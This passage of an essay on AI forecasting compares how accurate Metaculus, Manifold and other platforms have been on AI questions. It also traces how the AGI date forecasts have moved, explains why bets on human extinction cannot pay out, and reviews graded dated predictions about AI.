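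One critic of Manifold compared its Brier score, 0.168 at the time, with the 0.111 that Metaculus reported for itself, and concluded that Manifold's predictions were not particularly good. The critic conceded that the two sites' questions were not all the same, but this weakens the comparison more than the critic allowed. wasabipesto, whose project *Calibration City* tracks the accuracy of several platforms, calls it unfair to compare their overall scores directly, because some platforms create dozens of markets a day on whether a number will fall in a certain range, while others have fewer markets that run for longer and are more uncertain. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a Brier score of 0.025 on 7,661 markets from that real-money site, but this doesn't show that its traders are seven times as accurate as Manifold's.

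The score also depends on when the forecast is taken. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an independent analysis from 2023, gave Metaculus a Brier score of 0.126, while the site itself showed 0.092 for what seemed to be the same questions. The analysis used the average over the whole time each question was open. The site's default setting scored the forecast that stood when each question resolved, by which time the answer is often obvious.

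### Comparing the sites on the same questions

A Metaculus employee avoided most of these problems by scoring both sites on 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. The comparison averaged each site's Brier score over only the period when a question was open on both. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64. The gap of 0.023 is less than half the 0.057 in the critic's comparison, which suggests that differences between the questions explain much of the larger gap.

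The gap would be too consistent to attribute to luck if the questions were independent, but many were about the war in Ukraine, so their outcomes may have been related. The person running the bot chose all the questions from Metaculus by personal preference, and Metaculus had many more forecasters on them. A commenter suspected that some of the Manifold copies had fewer than ten trades.

wasabipesto later linked 931 markets that asked the same things on Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. No site won on every topic. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, and Metaculus was the best on science. Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen commented that he was "slightly peeved" at how low Manifold ranked. Metaculus is probably the more accurate of the two sites on questions they share, but neither comparison gives a separate result for AI.

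### Metaculus on AI

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the artificial intelligence category, compared with 0.126 across all subjects. The community prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The analysis describes the AI score as close to random, since always predicting 50% earns 0.25. Always predicting the base rate for these questions, 36.5%, would have scored slightly better than the community, at 0.232.

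Metaculus replied that 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. Across four AI categories, it counted 64 resolved yes-or-no questions (a different 64 from those the bot copied), on which the community scored 0.207. It argued that this was far from chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to score worse than 0.207 on any event with a probability between about 30% and 70%. Metaculus also ran a simulation in which every event had the probability the community gave it, and the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

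The simulation shows that the results are compatible with perfect calibration, but this doesn't answer the complaint that the forecasts contained little information, because a crowd that stated the base rate every time would also be perfectly calibrated. If the base rate on the 64 questions was again about 36.5%, a score of 0.207 means a skill score of 0.11. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most, which may well be true and would explain the low skill, but it would not make the forecasts any more useful.

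The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which treats "will the answer be below this?" as a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold and averages the Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, while a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the whole permitted range would have scored 0.172. That benchmark is easy to beat because it gives absurd answers as much weight as sensible ones. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an earlier review, found that forecasters were overconfident on questions that were not yes-or-no, with surprises in both directions.

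Metaculus also calculates a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. It scored 0.182 on the 64 AI questions. A forecaster with a score of 0.19 on them would have beaten one Metaculus crowd and lost to the other. The difference was larger on forecasts made well in advance. These are the Brier scores for the artificial intelligence category on Metaculus's track record page in 2023:

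| Time before resolution | Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

A year ahead, the Metaculus community's forecasts on AI questions were slightly less accurate than guessing 50% every time. The Metaculus Prediction seems to get more accurate at longer horizons, but this can't be a real effect and is probably due to each row covering fewer and different questions. Many more AI questions have resolved since 2023, so the exact figures are out of date. In 2023, Metaculus could score only eight questions five years ahead across all subjects, and the community scored 0.278 on them.

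### Manifold on AI

The August 2026 post on Manifold has far more data. Its author had Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, download Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets. The author dropped markets that had lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, about a third of the total, and scored the rest at three moments: three days after opening, halfway to resolution, and three days before resolution. Here are the skill scores for some of the tags that users attach to markets, with US politics for comparison:

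| Tag | Markets | Resolved yes | Skill after 3 days | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openai | 1,314 | 34% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| ai | 4,215 | 32% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| technical-ai-timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| ai-safety | 464 | 24% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| us-politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |

Of the 100 tags in the post, "ai" ranks a little above the middle for Manifold traders' early skill. Traders had less early skill on "ai-safety", even though its early Brier score was better, at about 0.16 compared with about 0.18 for "ai" (both calculated from the table). The AI safety score was better only because fewer of those markets resolved yes.

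Across all subjects, prices were too high by about 8 percentage points early on, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near the end. The author could not explain this. One likely cause is that markets tend to open at 50% while only 36% resolve yes, so a price that has barely moved after three days will usually be too high. The data also include 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, of which only 16% resolved yes. Traders greatly overestimated the chance that people would keep these resolutions, and the skill score after three days was −0.28. The bias is therefore only weak evidence that prices in Manifold's AI markets in particular are too high.

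Accuracy improved with trading volume, but most of the gain came with the first 1,000 mana of trading, and there was none beyond 10,000. Manifold similarly says its calibration stops improving between 10 and 20 traders. For AI forecasts, a market's lifespan matters more. On markets that took about a year to resolve, prices three days after opening were barely better than the base rate, and on thinly traded ones they were worse.

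A reader then pointed out that the method had look-ahead bias, because the author had selected markets using facts that nobody could have known when the forecasts were made, such as how many traders a market would eventually attract and how long it would last. Suppose a market asks whether an AI will prove a famous conjecture by 2030, and one does so in 2026. The post would treat it as a short market and take its last price from three days before the proof, although a trader that day would have thought the market had four years left to run. Sorting markets by how long they lasted also partly sorts them by their answers, because a question with a deadline can resolve early only if the answer is yes.

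The author agreed and tried to redo the analysis using each market's planned closing date, but found that Manifold overwrites that date when a market resolves early. The author then decided to hide the post, saying it was surprisingly hard to remove the bias and still compare the same markets at all three moments. No corrected version seems to have appeared.

This problem affects the early scores least, because the three-day snapshot depends only on when the market opened. The filters still affect which markets are counted, so 0.165 is a rough estimate. The midpoint and late scores depend directly on the resolution date. The late score of 0.637 can't be applied to an AI market trading today, because nobody knows whether that market is three days from resolving.

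### How the AGI dates have moved

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when a single system will be able to pass a kind of Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human), do well on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter criteria, including a two-hour Turing test with images and audio in which the judges try to expose the system as a machine.

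Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Commenters on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) recalled that the AGI date had fallen to 2032 by August 2020 and risen to 2047 by October 2021. In April 2022 it dropped from about 2042 to 2036 within days, and by 19 April it was 2033, according to *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022).

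In May 2022 the AI company DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that could hold a conversation, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm. The Metaculus date fell again, to 2029 and then to 2028 by the end of October. It had fallen by more in April, before Gato was announced, although people remember the later fall as the Gato jump.

By early 2023 the median was January 2026. That month has passed, and in late October 2026 the question was still open. The medians since then are as follows, with the March 2026 figure from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which keeps a copy of the page:

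| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 or earlier | | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| Early August 2025 | | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| Late August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
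| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

Within two years, the forecast date for general AI moved about three years later and then two and a half years earlier. The forecast date for weakly general AI was just under two years away in both December 2024 and October 2025. That could reflect a consistent view rather than repeated postponement, because someone who thinks the event has a 2.9% chance of happening each month will always have a median two years away until it happens. A median date that passes without the event is not a failed forecast either, since about half of them should pass that way.

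Some of the forecasts also appear to be stale. In late October 2026, a quarter of the Metaculus crowd's probability for weakly general AI still fell before 23 September 2026. Some forecasters may believe that an existing system qualifies and that Metaculus will eventually rule that it does. Others have probably not looked at the question for a long time.

Manifold's copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gave an expected date of 2036 in April 2026. Its traders didn't necessarily disagree with Metaculus, because Manifold reports the mean, and a small chance of AGI in 2080 makes a mean later while barely affecting a median. The market also had only 23 traders.

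### A slow crowd or real news

Yudkowsky was partly referring to Gato when he called Metaculus's shifts "excruciatingly predictable." One of his defenders agreed that the crowd should have moved earlier. Whether they are right depends on what people learned from Gato that they could not have known before.

A forecaster who uses all the available evidence can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. If Anna thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and expects to say 70% next month, she should say 70% now. But she can expect to change her mind by a lot. Let p₀ be her probability today and p₁ her probability next month. Since p₁ must equal p₀ on average,

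average of (p₁ − p₀)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − average of p₁(1 − p₁)

The left side is how far her forecast moves, and the right side is how much her uncertainty falls. A single jump from 50% to 80% gives 0.09 on both sides, so a large jump is fine if it leaves her that much surer. If she moves from 50% to 80% in three equal steps, the total movement is only 0.03, but her uncertainty still falls by 0.09. Someone who often does this is reacting too slowly. If she goes from 50% to 80% and back, the total movement is 0.18, but her uncertainty is the same as when she started. Someone who often does this is overreacting.

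*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* applied this test, from a 2021 paper by the economist Ned Augenblick, to the second half of each question's life. On 199 AI questions, the average movement was 0.022 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.014. If anything, this suggests the crowd overreacted, but the data were too noisy to rule out correct updating.

The test needs many forecasts, so it can't show whether a single jump was justified. But the history of the AGI date suggests that its movements weren't easy to predict. The date moved fifteen years later between August 2020 and October 2021, then almost twenty years earlier over the following year. A commenter on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a forum post from March 2023, fitted a line to the forecasts since the start of 2022. The date was getting 16 years closer each year, and extending the line put AGI's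 arrival at Halloween 2023.

Gato also gave at least some forecasters new information. One said their main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to combine language and game-playing in a single system, and they moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026 after Gato did so. That change was reasonable given the question's wording, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast AI was improving. In April, by contrast, part of the fall may have come from new forecasters, who can move the median a long way even if nobody changes their mind. About 60 joined the question within a few days, while it was getting a lot of attention online, increasing the total by roughly 20%.

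In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), users predicted what arrival date for AGI the site's top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. When the question closed on 26 April, just over two months earlier, the crowd expected the answer to be May 2035, with a 50% chance that it would fall between May 2031 and October 2040. The answer was June 2030, which was earlier than that range. Half of all such ranges should miss, so this single miss is weak evidence that the crowd was slow to update.

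### What it takes to beat the crowd on a distant question

In October 2026 the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that someone would announce general AI by 26 March 2028. Suppose Frank says 75%. As in the IMO bet, the outcome would favour one side, this time by three to one. It would favour Frank if the announcement comes by that date and the crowd if it doesn't. Being right would be useful evidence for Frank, but not nearly enough to make him an authority.

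Frank may also have won only because he always expects more from AI than other people do. That habit would have helped him over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most experts, superforecasters and members of the public had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. But a habitual sceptic who said in early 2023 that weakly general AI would come later than January 2026 also beat Metaculus. To tell insight from habit, one would need many questions, including some on which Frank expected more from AI than the crowd did and some on which he expected less. One would also have to compare his forecasts with the crowd's on the same day, and preferably with the Metaculus Prediction, because the community's record on AI a year ahead is so easy to match.

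A forecaster has not beaten the crowd just because the crowd later moved toward their view. Someone who said in October 2021 that Metaculus's AGI date of 2047 was much too late would have seen it fall to 2028 within about a year. They would have been right about where the Metaculus forecast was heading, and on a market like Manifold they could have sold at a profit. But neither AGI question had resolved by late October 2026, so nobody yet had a score for predicting when AGI would arrive.

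## Why extinction bets cannot pay, and what survival shows

People who bet on human extinction can't collect if they are right, unlike people who bet that AGI will arrive. Manifold and Metaculus still publish probabilities of extinction, and people quote them in arguments about AI, so it matters what they measure.

### Why a YES share is worthless

People can read an ordinary market price as a forecast because traders make money by correcting wrong prices, as Gwern explains in *Prediction Markets*. This reasoning holds only if the winners get paid whatever the outcome.

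That assumption fails for extinction. Suppose a trader cares only about how much mana they will have after the deadline, and assigns probability p to AI killing everyone by then. A YES share pays 1 mana if everyone dies, when no one is left to collect it, and nothing if humanity survives, so it is worthless to the trader whatever p is.

A NO share pays 1 mana if humanity survives. If everyone dies, it pays nothing, but any mana the trader had kept would be useless too. The NO share is as good as 1 mana in every future where the trader can use mana, so even someone who is 90% sure of doom should buy NO at any price below 1 mana. If all traders thought this way, the price of YES would fall almost to zero whether they believed the risk was 1% or 90%.

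Metaculus's scores have the same weakness. The log score normally rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe, but it gives them a reason to understate the risk of extinction. A forecaster who believes p and states q has an expected log score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The first term covers extinction, after which nobody is left to receive a score. A forecaster who ignores that term does best by stating q = 0, whatever p is. If humanity reaches 2100, a forecast of 1% will have earned a baseline score of +99 and a forecast of 10% only +85.

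### What holds the prices up

In practice, Manifold's prices for AI-caused extinction are well above zero. A market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 had 814 traders and stood at 14% in June 2026, according to *Manifold Creator*, the profile page of the market's creator, Dillard. In Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*, where traders choose between five possible futures, the option that AI causes "our extinction or similar" stood at 9% in August 2025.

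The Metaculus figures are lower. A question by jzima (2017) on human extinction from any cause by 2100 stood at 1% in November 2025. A question by lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, stood at 2% in October 2025. Together, the forecasts imply that if AI reduced the population below 5,000, there would be at least a 50% chance that someone survived. Few people can believe that, though rounding and different sets of forecasters may explain the mismatch.

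Manifold's prices stay up partly because some traders don't mind losing. In a market whose pool started with 1,000 shares of each kind, a trader who moves the price from 5% to 14% loses 174 mana if humanity survives, or about 17 cents at 1,000 mana to the dollar. Some of these traders may be stating an honest belief. The description of Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to* argues that people already have a strong reason to give accurate information if it might help prevent the destruction of everything they value. But then the price depends on who is willing to spend mana to be heard, and how much they have. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls", and the LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck also compared them to opinion polls. The creator of the five-futures market agrees, and plans to use the market's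 own probabilities as a guide when resolving it.

Other traders may buy YES to resell it. Someone who buys at 14% and sells at 20% after some alarming news profits before any extinction happens. Each buyer who plans to resell needs a later buyer, and whoever holds the shares at the end gets nothing. The strategy can work as long as some people are willing to buy YES to make a point. The price then partly reflects guesses about how frightened other traders will be next year.

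Traders who think the YES price is too high can push it down by buying NO shares, but the return is small. At a YES price of 14%, a NO share costs 0.86 mana and pays 1 mana in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. A trader who wants 5% a year and has no free loan would pay less than 0.03 mana for the share, so they would have no reason to buy it until YES rose above 97%. On a question that closes at the start of 2030, the same trader in December 2026 would buy NO only if YES were above about 14%.

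The price of an extinction bet doesn't measure what traders believe, though the prediction that it will fall to zero is wrong. A price of 14% for extinction by 2100 could come from traders who nearly all expect humanity to survive, or from traders who are mostly terrified.

The comments on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* show how inconsistent these forecasts can be. A trader called jack, defending an earlier price of 14%, multiplied five Metaculus forecasts: 50% for weakly general AI by the beginning of 2027, 48% for superintelligence within three years of that, 50% for a bad outcome, 75% that a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people would kill at least 95%, and 40% for extinction after a decline of that size. The product is 3.6%, and jack thought the true figure was much higher because the events are correlated. Yet Metaculus's direct forecast of extinction by 2100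 was then only 1.4%, although it covered seventy more years. Jack also noted an exception to the rule that YES can't pay. The question counts only biological humans, so YES bettors could collect if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers.

### Loans paid in advance

The best-known fix is to pay the pessimist first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers fear of AI fanciful, sent Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but not if someone builds an AGI and turns it loose. If everyone appears to be alive,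 the world counts as not having ended, even if an AI might be deceiving them.

The bet is a loan for just under 13 years, and its interest rate above inflation is

(200/100)^(1/12.9) − 1 = 5.5% a year

These terms don't imply a particular probability of doom, because an ordinary loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. If a dollar in 2017 and an inflation-adjusted dollar in 2030 are worth the same to Yudkowsky, he breaks even on the bet at a 50% chance of doom, because 100 − 0.5 × 200 = 0. But that calculation ignores the option of borrowing elsewhere. Suppose he could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 2% above inflation. By 2030 he would owe the bank $129 in 2017 money, compared with the $200 he owes Caplan, and he would owe either sum only if he survived. The bank loan is therefore cheaper whether he thinks the chance of doom is 1% or 99%. Caplan likewise described his own side as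 primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet therefore shows that he either lacked a cheaper loan or wanted something besides the money. He did have another motive, at least half in jest. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this talent for winning bets to prevent the end of the world.

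*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a larger bet that followed in 2024. Colbourn, an investor, thought that AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000, adjusted for inflation. That implies an interest rate of about 21% a year above inflation.

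Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Colbourn could have borrowed the money elsewhere and repaid about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might become more expensive. His main reasons were that PauseAI needed the money now and that he wanted to show he was serious. He offered to bet up to $250,000. Another commenter disliked the publicity motive because it makes a bet a worse guide to what someone believes, which seems right. Colbourn's willingness to pay 21% is good evidence that he was worried, but the rate can't be converted into his probability of doom.

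The lender also risks not being repaid. One commenter on *[link] Betting on bad futures* argued that a pessimist would spend everything before the predicted date and be unable to repay. Another replied that the pessimist could still work to pay off the debt. A borrower who sets the repayment aside instead ties up more money than they received. Colbourn looked into using his house as security but heard that the contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, yet expected to realise only 90% of the bet's potential benefits. He considered the risk that Colbourn wouldn't pay in full far more important than the risk of extinction.

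Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that only Yudkowsky had taken his terms until Colbourn accepted $250 in return for $500 plus inflation in January 2030. The bet runs for less than four years, so the rate is at least 19% a year. Caplan adds that pessimists would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years if they took their own view seriously, but that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. How much someone borrows is a better test than whether they accept one small bet, because a person who expects to die soon has less reason to save. But the argument works only against people who are nearly certain of doom within a few years and would rather spend money on themselves than on preventing it. Colbourn put the chance of doom at perhaps 60%, which left a 40% chance that he would have to repay whatever he borrowed.

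### Bets that survivors can settle

Another solution is to bet on disasters that would leave people alive to settle the bet. In February 2026, prices on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* added up to a 36% chance by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The market had only eight traders, so these figures are hardly better than the opinions of eight people.

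Anyone who creates such a market also has to decide what counts as a disaster caused by AI. In Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, the creator planned to consider how much an AI had contributed to making a pathogen dangerous, how good the laboratory's safety record was, and how much human error was to blame. A commenter still thought markets like this should replace the ones on extinction.

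Scrooge McDuck argues that disasters tend to follow a power law, with a few very large ones and many smaller ones. If AI disasters did too, people could estimate the risk of the largest from the frequency of the rest. The estimate would depend heavily on how quickly frequency falls as size increases. A disaster that kills 8 billion people is 8,000 times as large as one that kills a million. It would be 8,000 times rarer if frequency is inversely proportional to size, but only about 90 times rarer if frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of size. Nobody has enough data on AI disasters to distinguish these cases.

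And there may be no smaller disasters first. The total risk is

P(extinction) = P(warning) × P(extinction | warning) + P(no warning) × P(extinction | no warning)

where a warning is an earlier disaster that people survive. Only the first factor, P(warning), is something that traders can bet on and be sure of collecting. Under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* in under three months, which stood at 5% in March 2025, a comment that is apparently Yudkowsky's makes this point. It argues that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, so traders are really betting on the much narrower case in which half a billion people die and Manifold still pays out. A low price on that market is no comfort to someone who shares his view.

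Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, covers both good and bad effects of AI. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan considers it plausible that the world has changed dramatically enough by the end of 2044, for example through a fourfold rise in world output. If Karnofsky wins because AI has made everyone rich, the result will count against Caplan's scepticism about AI but won't support the pessimists.

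A conditional market instead returns traders' stakes unless some condition is met, so its price estimates the chance of an event given that condition. The forecaster Matthew Barnett used this design in Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* to ask whether Yudkowsky will then admit he was wrong. The condition is that human workers' share of world output falls below the share paid to advanced AI systems, and that some people are still alive two years later. For the market to resolve YES, Yudkowsky must clearly state in public within those two years that his prediction of probable doom was incorrect. If everyone dies, the market resolves to N/A. In December 2025 it had 22 traders and a price of 46%.

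This solves the payment problem, because both sides can collect in the only worlds where the bet counts. However, it measures how Yudkowsky would behave, not how likely doom is. According to the market's description, he expects everyone to die unless researchers make breakthroughs in AI safety. If they do and the economy is then automated peacefully, he will have no error to admit and the market will resolve to NO. It will also resolve to NO if he was wrong and refuses to say so.

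Making a bet on extinction conditional on a warning instead of on survival doesn't solve the payment problem, because nearly everyone who bet YES would be dead if they won. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* had two traders in May 2026. They put the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive at 66% if an AI catastrophe happens before 2050 and the response is insufficient, and at 4% if the response is sufficient.

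The remaining workaround is to reward people for predicting another group's answers. Traders on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* bet on whether the median answer in the next large survey of AI researchers would exceed 5%. In March 2026 they put the chance at 64%. Either side can collect as soon as the survey comes out, and traders can win without having a view about extinction. But the surveyed researchers have no more reason than anyone else to be accurate.

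One could also ask two groups of forecasters to predict each other's median. But if each group expects the other to say 1%, everyone does best by saying 1%, and the same is true of 30%. The method works only if people think others will most likely answer honestly.

Some markets leave the judgement to future experts. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of risk to assume in 2023*, the creator promises to poll philosophers, forecasters and, if there are any, superintelligences. The price was 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders. One trader asked what would happen if the creator was dead by 2100. The experts will also know how things turned out, so it will be hard for them to judge without hindsight what people should have believed in 2023.

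### What a passed date shows

If no bet can reveal the probability of doom, people can still learn something when a predicted date passes. Suppose Anna says there is a 60% chance of some event by the end of 2026, Ben says 10%, and it doesn't happen. Anna gave that outcome a probability of 0.4 and Ben gave it 0.9, so the result favours Ben by

0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25

Someone who had trusted Anna and Ben equally should now give Ben's view odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%. This is evidence against Anna's forecast but doesn't refute it, because she gave a 40% chance that nothing would happen. If the event had happened, it would have favoured her by six to one. If she had given the event a 95% chance, its absence would have favoured Ben by 18 to one, and if she had said it was certain, its absence would have refuted her forecast.

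Most forecasts spread their probability over many years. Suppose Anna's 60% covers ten years at six percentage points a year, and Ben's 10% covers the same years at one point a year. This is how the evidence builds up if nothing happens:

| Years without the event | Probability Anna gave this | Probability Ben gave this | Odds in favour of Ben | Anna's updated chance by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
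| 1 | 94% | 99% | 1.05 | 57% |
| 5 | 70% | 95% | 1.36 | 43% |
| 9 | 46% | 91% | 1.98 | 13% |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 2.25 | 0% |

People learn almost nothing from one quiet year. How a forecast's probability is spread across the years also matters. If Anna had put one percentage point on each of the first five years and eleven on each of the last five, her total would still be 60%, but after five quiet years she and Ben would have done equally well.

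The last column shows what Anna should say if she has learned nothing except that the event hasn't happened yet. After five years, her probability that it happens by the original deadline should have fallen to 43%. If she still says 60%, she needs to point to a new reason for alarm. She may instead keep predicting a 60% chance within the next ten years, which is consistent if she thinks the risk is constant at about 9% a year. But each decade that passes without the event multiplies the odds in Ben's favour by 2.25, so after three decades they would be 11 to one.

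### Whether survival counts as evidence

Anyone who checks whether an extinction forecast came true must be alive, so some people conclude that survival is no evidence at all. They argue that, given that somebody is around to read the record, it was certain to show survival whether Anna or Ben was right, so the odds should not change. This is a selection effect, like that of a phone survey asking people whether they answer their phones. When it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have removed the observers, it is sometimes called the anthropic shadow.

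The other side replies that survival was not certain when the forecasts were made. Beforehand, a person who reads both forecasts has a 40% chance of living past the deadline if Anna is right and a 90% chance if Ben is, so being alive afterwards is evidence for Ben's forecast. The standard example is a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If there are 100 imaginary worlds where Anna is right about the risk and 100 where Ben is, 40 of hers and 90 of his survive, so Ben is right in 69% of the surviving worlds.

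Those who discount survival can answer that this treats our world as a random draw from the survivors, when there may be only one world. They can also say that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas people born after a danger has passed exist only because it passed. The second answer is somewhat persuasive when people use the distant past to estimate how often catastrophes happen. It is much less persuasive for a forecast about 2030, because most of the people who will check it are alive now and can work out in advance what survival would show. The ordinary calculation seems right for them, and the odds should shift by a factor of 2.25.

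The selection effect makes a simple tally misleading. Every forecast of human extinction has failed so far, but that would be true in any world that still had people in it. The failures are evidence only to the extent that survival was more probable under one estimate of the risk than under another. Humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving ten independent periods if each carried a 10% risk of extinction, and a 90% chance if each carried a 1% risk, so surviving all ten favours the lower estimate by 2.6 to one.

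People can learn much more about a risk from knowing how the catastrophe would work than from having survived. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports that before the first atomic test, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere, and if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. If one physicist had put the risk at 10% and another at one in a million, the survival of the world would have favoured the second by only 1.1 to one, which is far weaker evidence than Bethe's calculation.

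The evidence from survival also depends on whether AGI arrived. Suppose Anna and Ben both give AGI a two-thirds chance of arriving by the deadline. Anna thinks doom would then be 90% likely and Ben thinks 15%, so their overall estimates of doom are 60% and 10%. If the deadline passes without AGI, the outcome favours neither, because both gave it a one-third chance. If AGI arrives and humanity survives past the deadline, the outcome favours Ben by 0.85 to 0.10, or 8.5 to one. The figure of 2.25 applies only if we know that humanity survived but not whether AGI arrived. Colbourn's debt to Grilo is due at the end of 2027. If he has to pay it and AGI hasn't arrived, that will be evidence against his short timeline but not against his 90% doom estimate.

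## Dated predictions by individuals that have fallen due

Many people have publicly predicted that AI would reach some milestone by a certain date, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. The results depend heavily on which predictions a reviewer chooses. Jessica Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 in her annual review, *2025 in AI predictions*. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were wrong or probably wrong. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The exception was Taylor's own prediction that models would still fail at word puzzles people find easy.

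Some of the misses were large. One person expected an AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of the year, but the high score Taylor cites is 37.2%. Another person was only a few months too early in predicting when a model as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit into 256 gigabytes of memory.

Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI. If AGI arrives in 2030 and eleven people each named a different year from 2025 to 2035, their average guess would be exactly right. But anyone grading them at the end of 2026 would find only two forecasts due, both too early, and would have to wait years to grade the people who guessed too late. So Taylor's result doesn't conflict with Todd's finding that most experts and superforecasters expected less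 progress than there was.

Choosing famous predictions also skews the sample, because bold claims attract more attention than cautious ones. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) at least includes both the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI and an optimist's forecasts among its five cases.

The best protection against selection is for forecasters to publish a whole list in advance and grade every item. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist sceptical of much of the excitement over AI, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with deadlines running to 2050. He began grading them annually a year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, also publishes and grades about ten predictions a year. Its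 69 grades since 2018 comprise 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit earns half a point. The choice matters more for its predictions from 2025, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, for a score of 20% or 45%. Its editors say that their misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. They marked this a miss, although they think later events confirmed it.

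### Moravec and Kurzweil

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that machines would match human intelligence in about 2010. He used what neuroscientists knew about the retina to estimate that the brain performs around 10 trillion operations a second, then extrapolated the growth of computing power to estimate when supercomputers would reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, so he was almost exactly right about the hardware. Human-level AI did not follow, because nobody knew what program to run on it.

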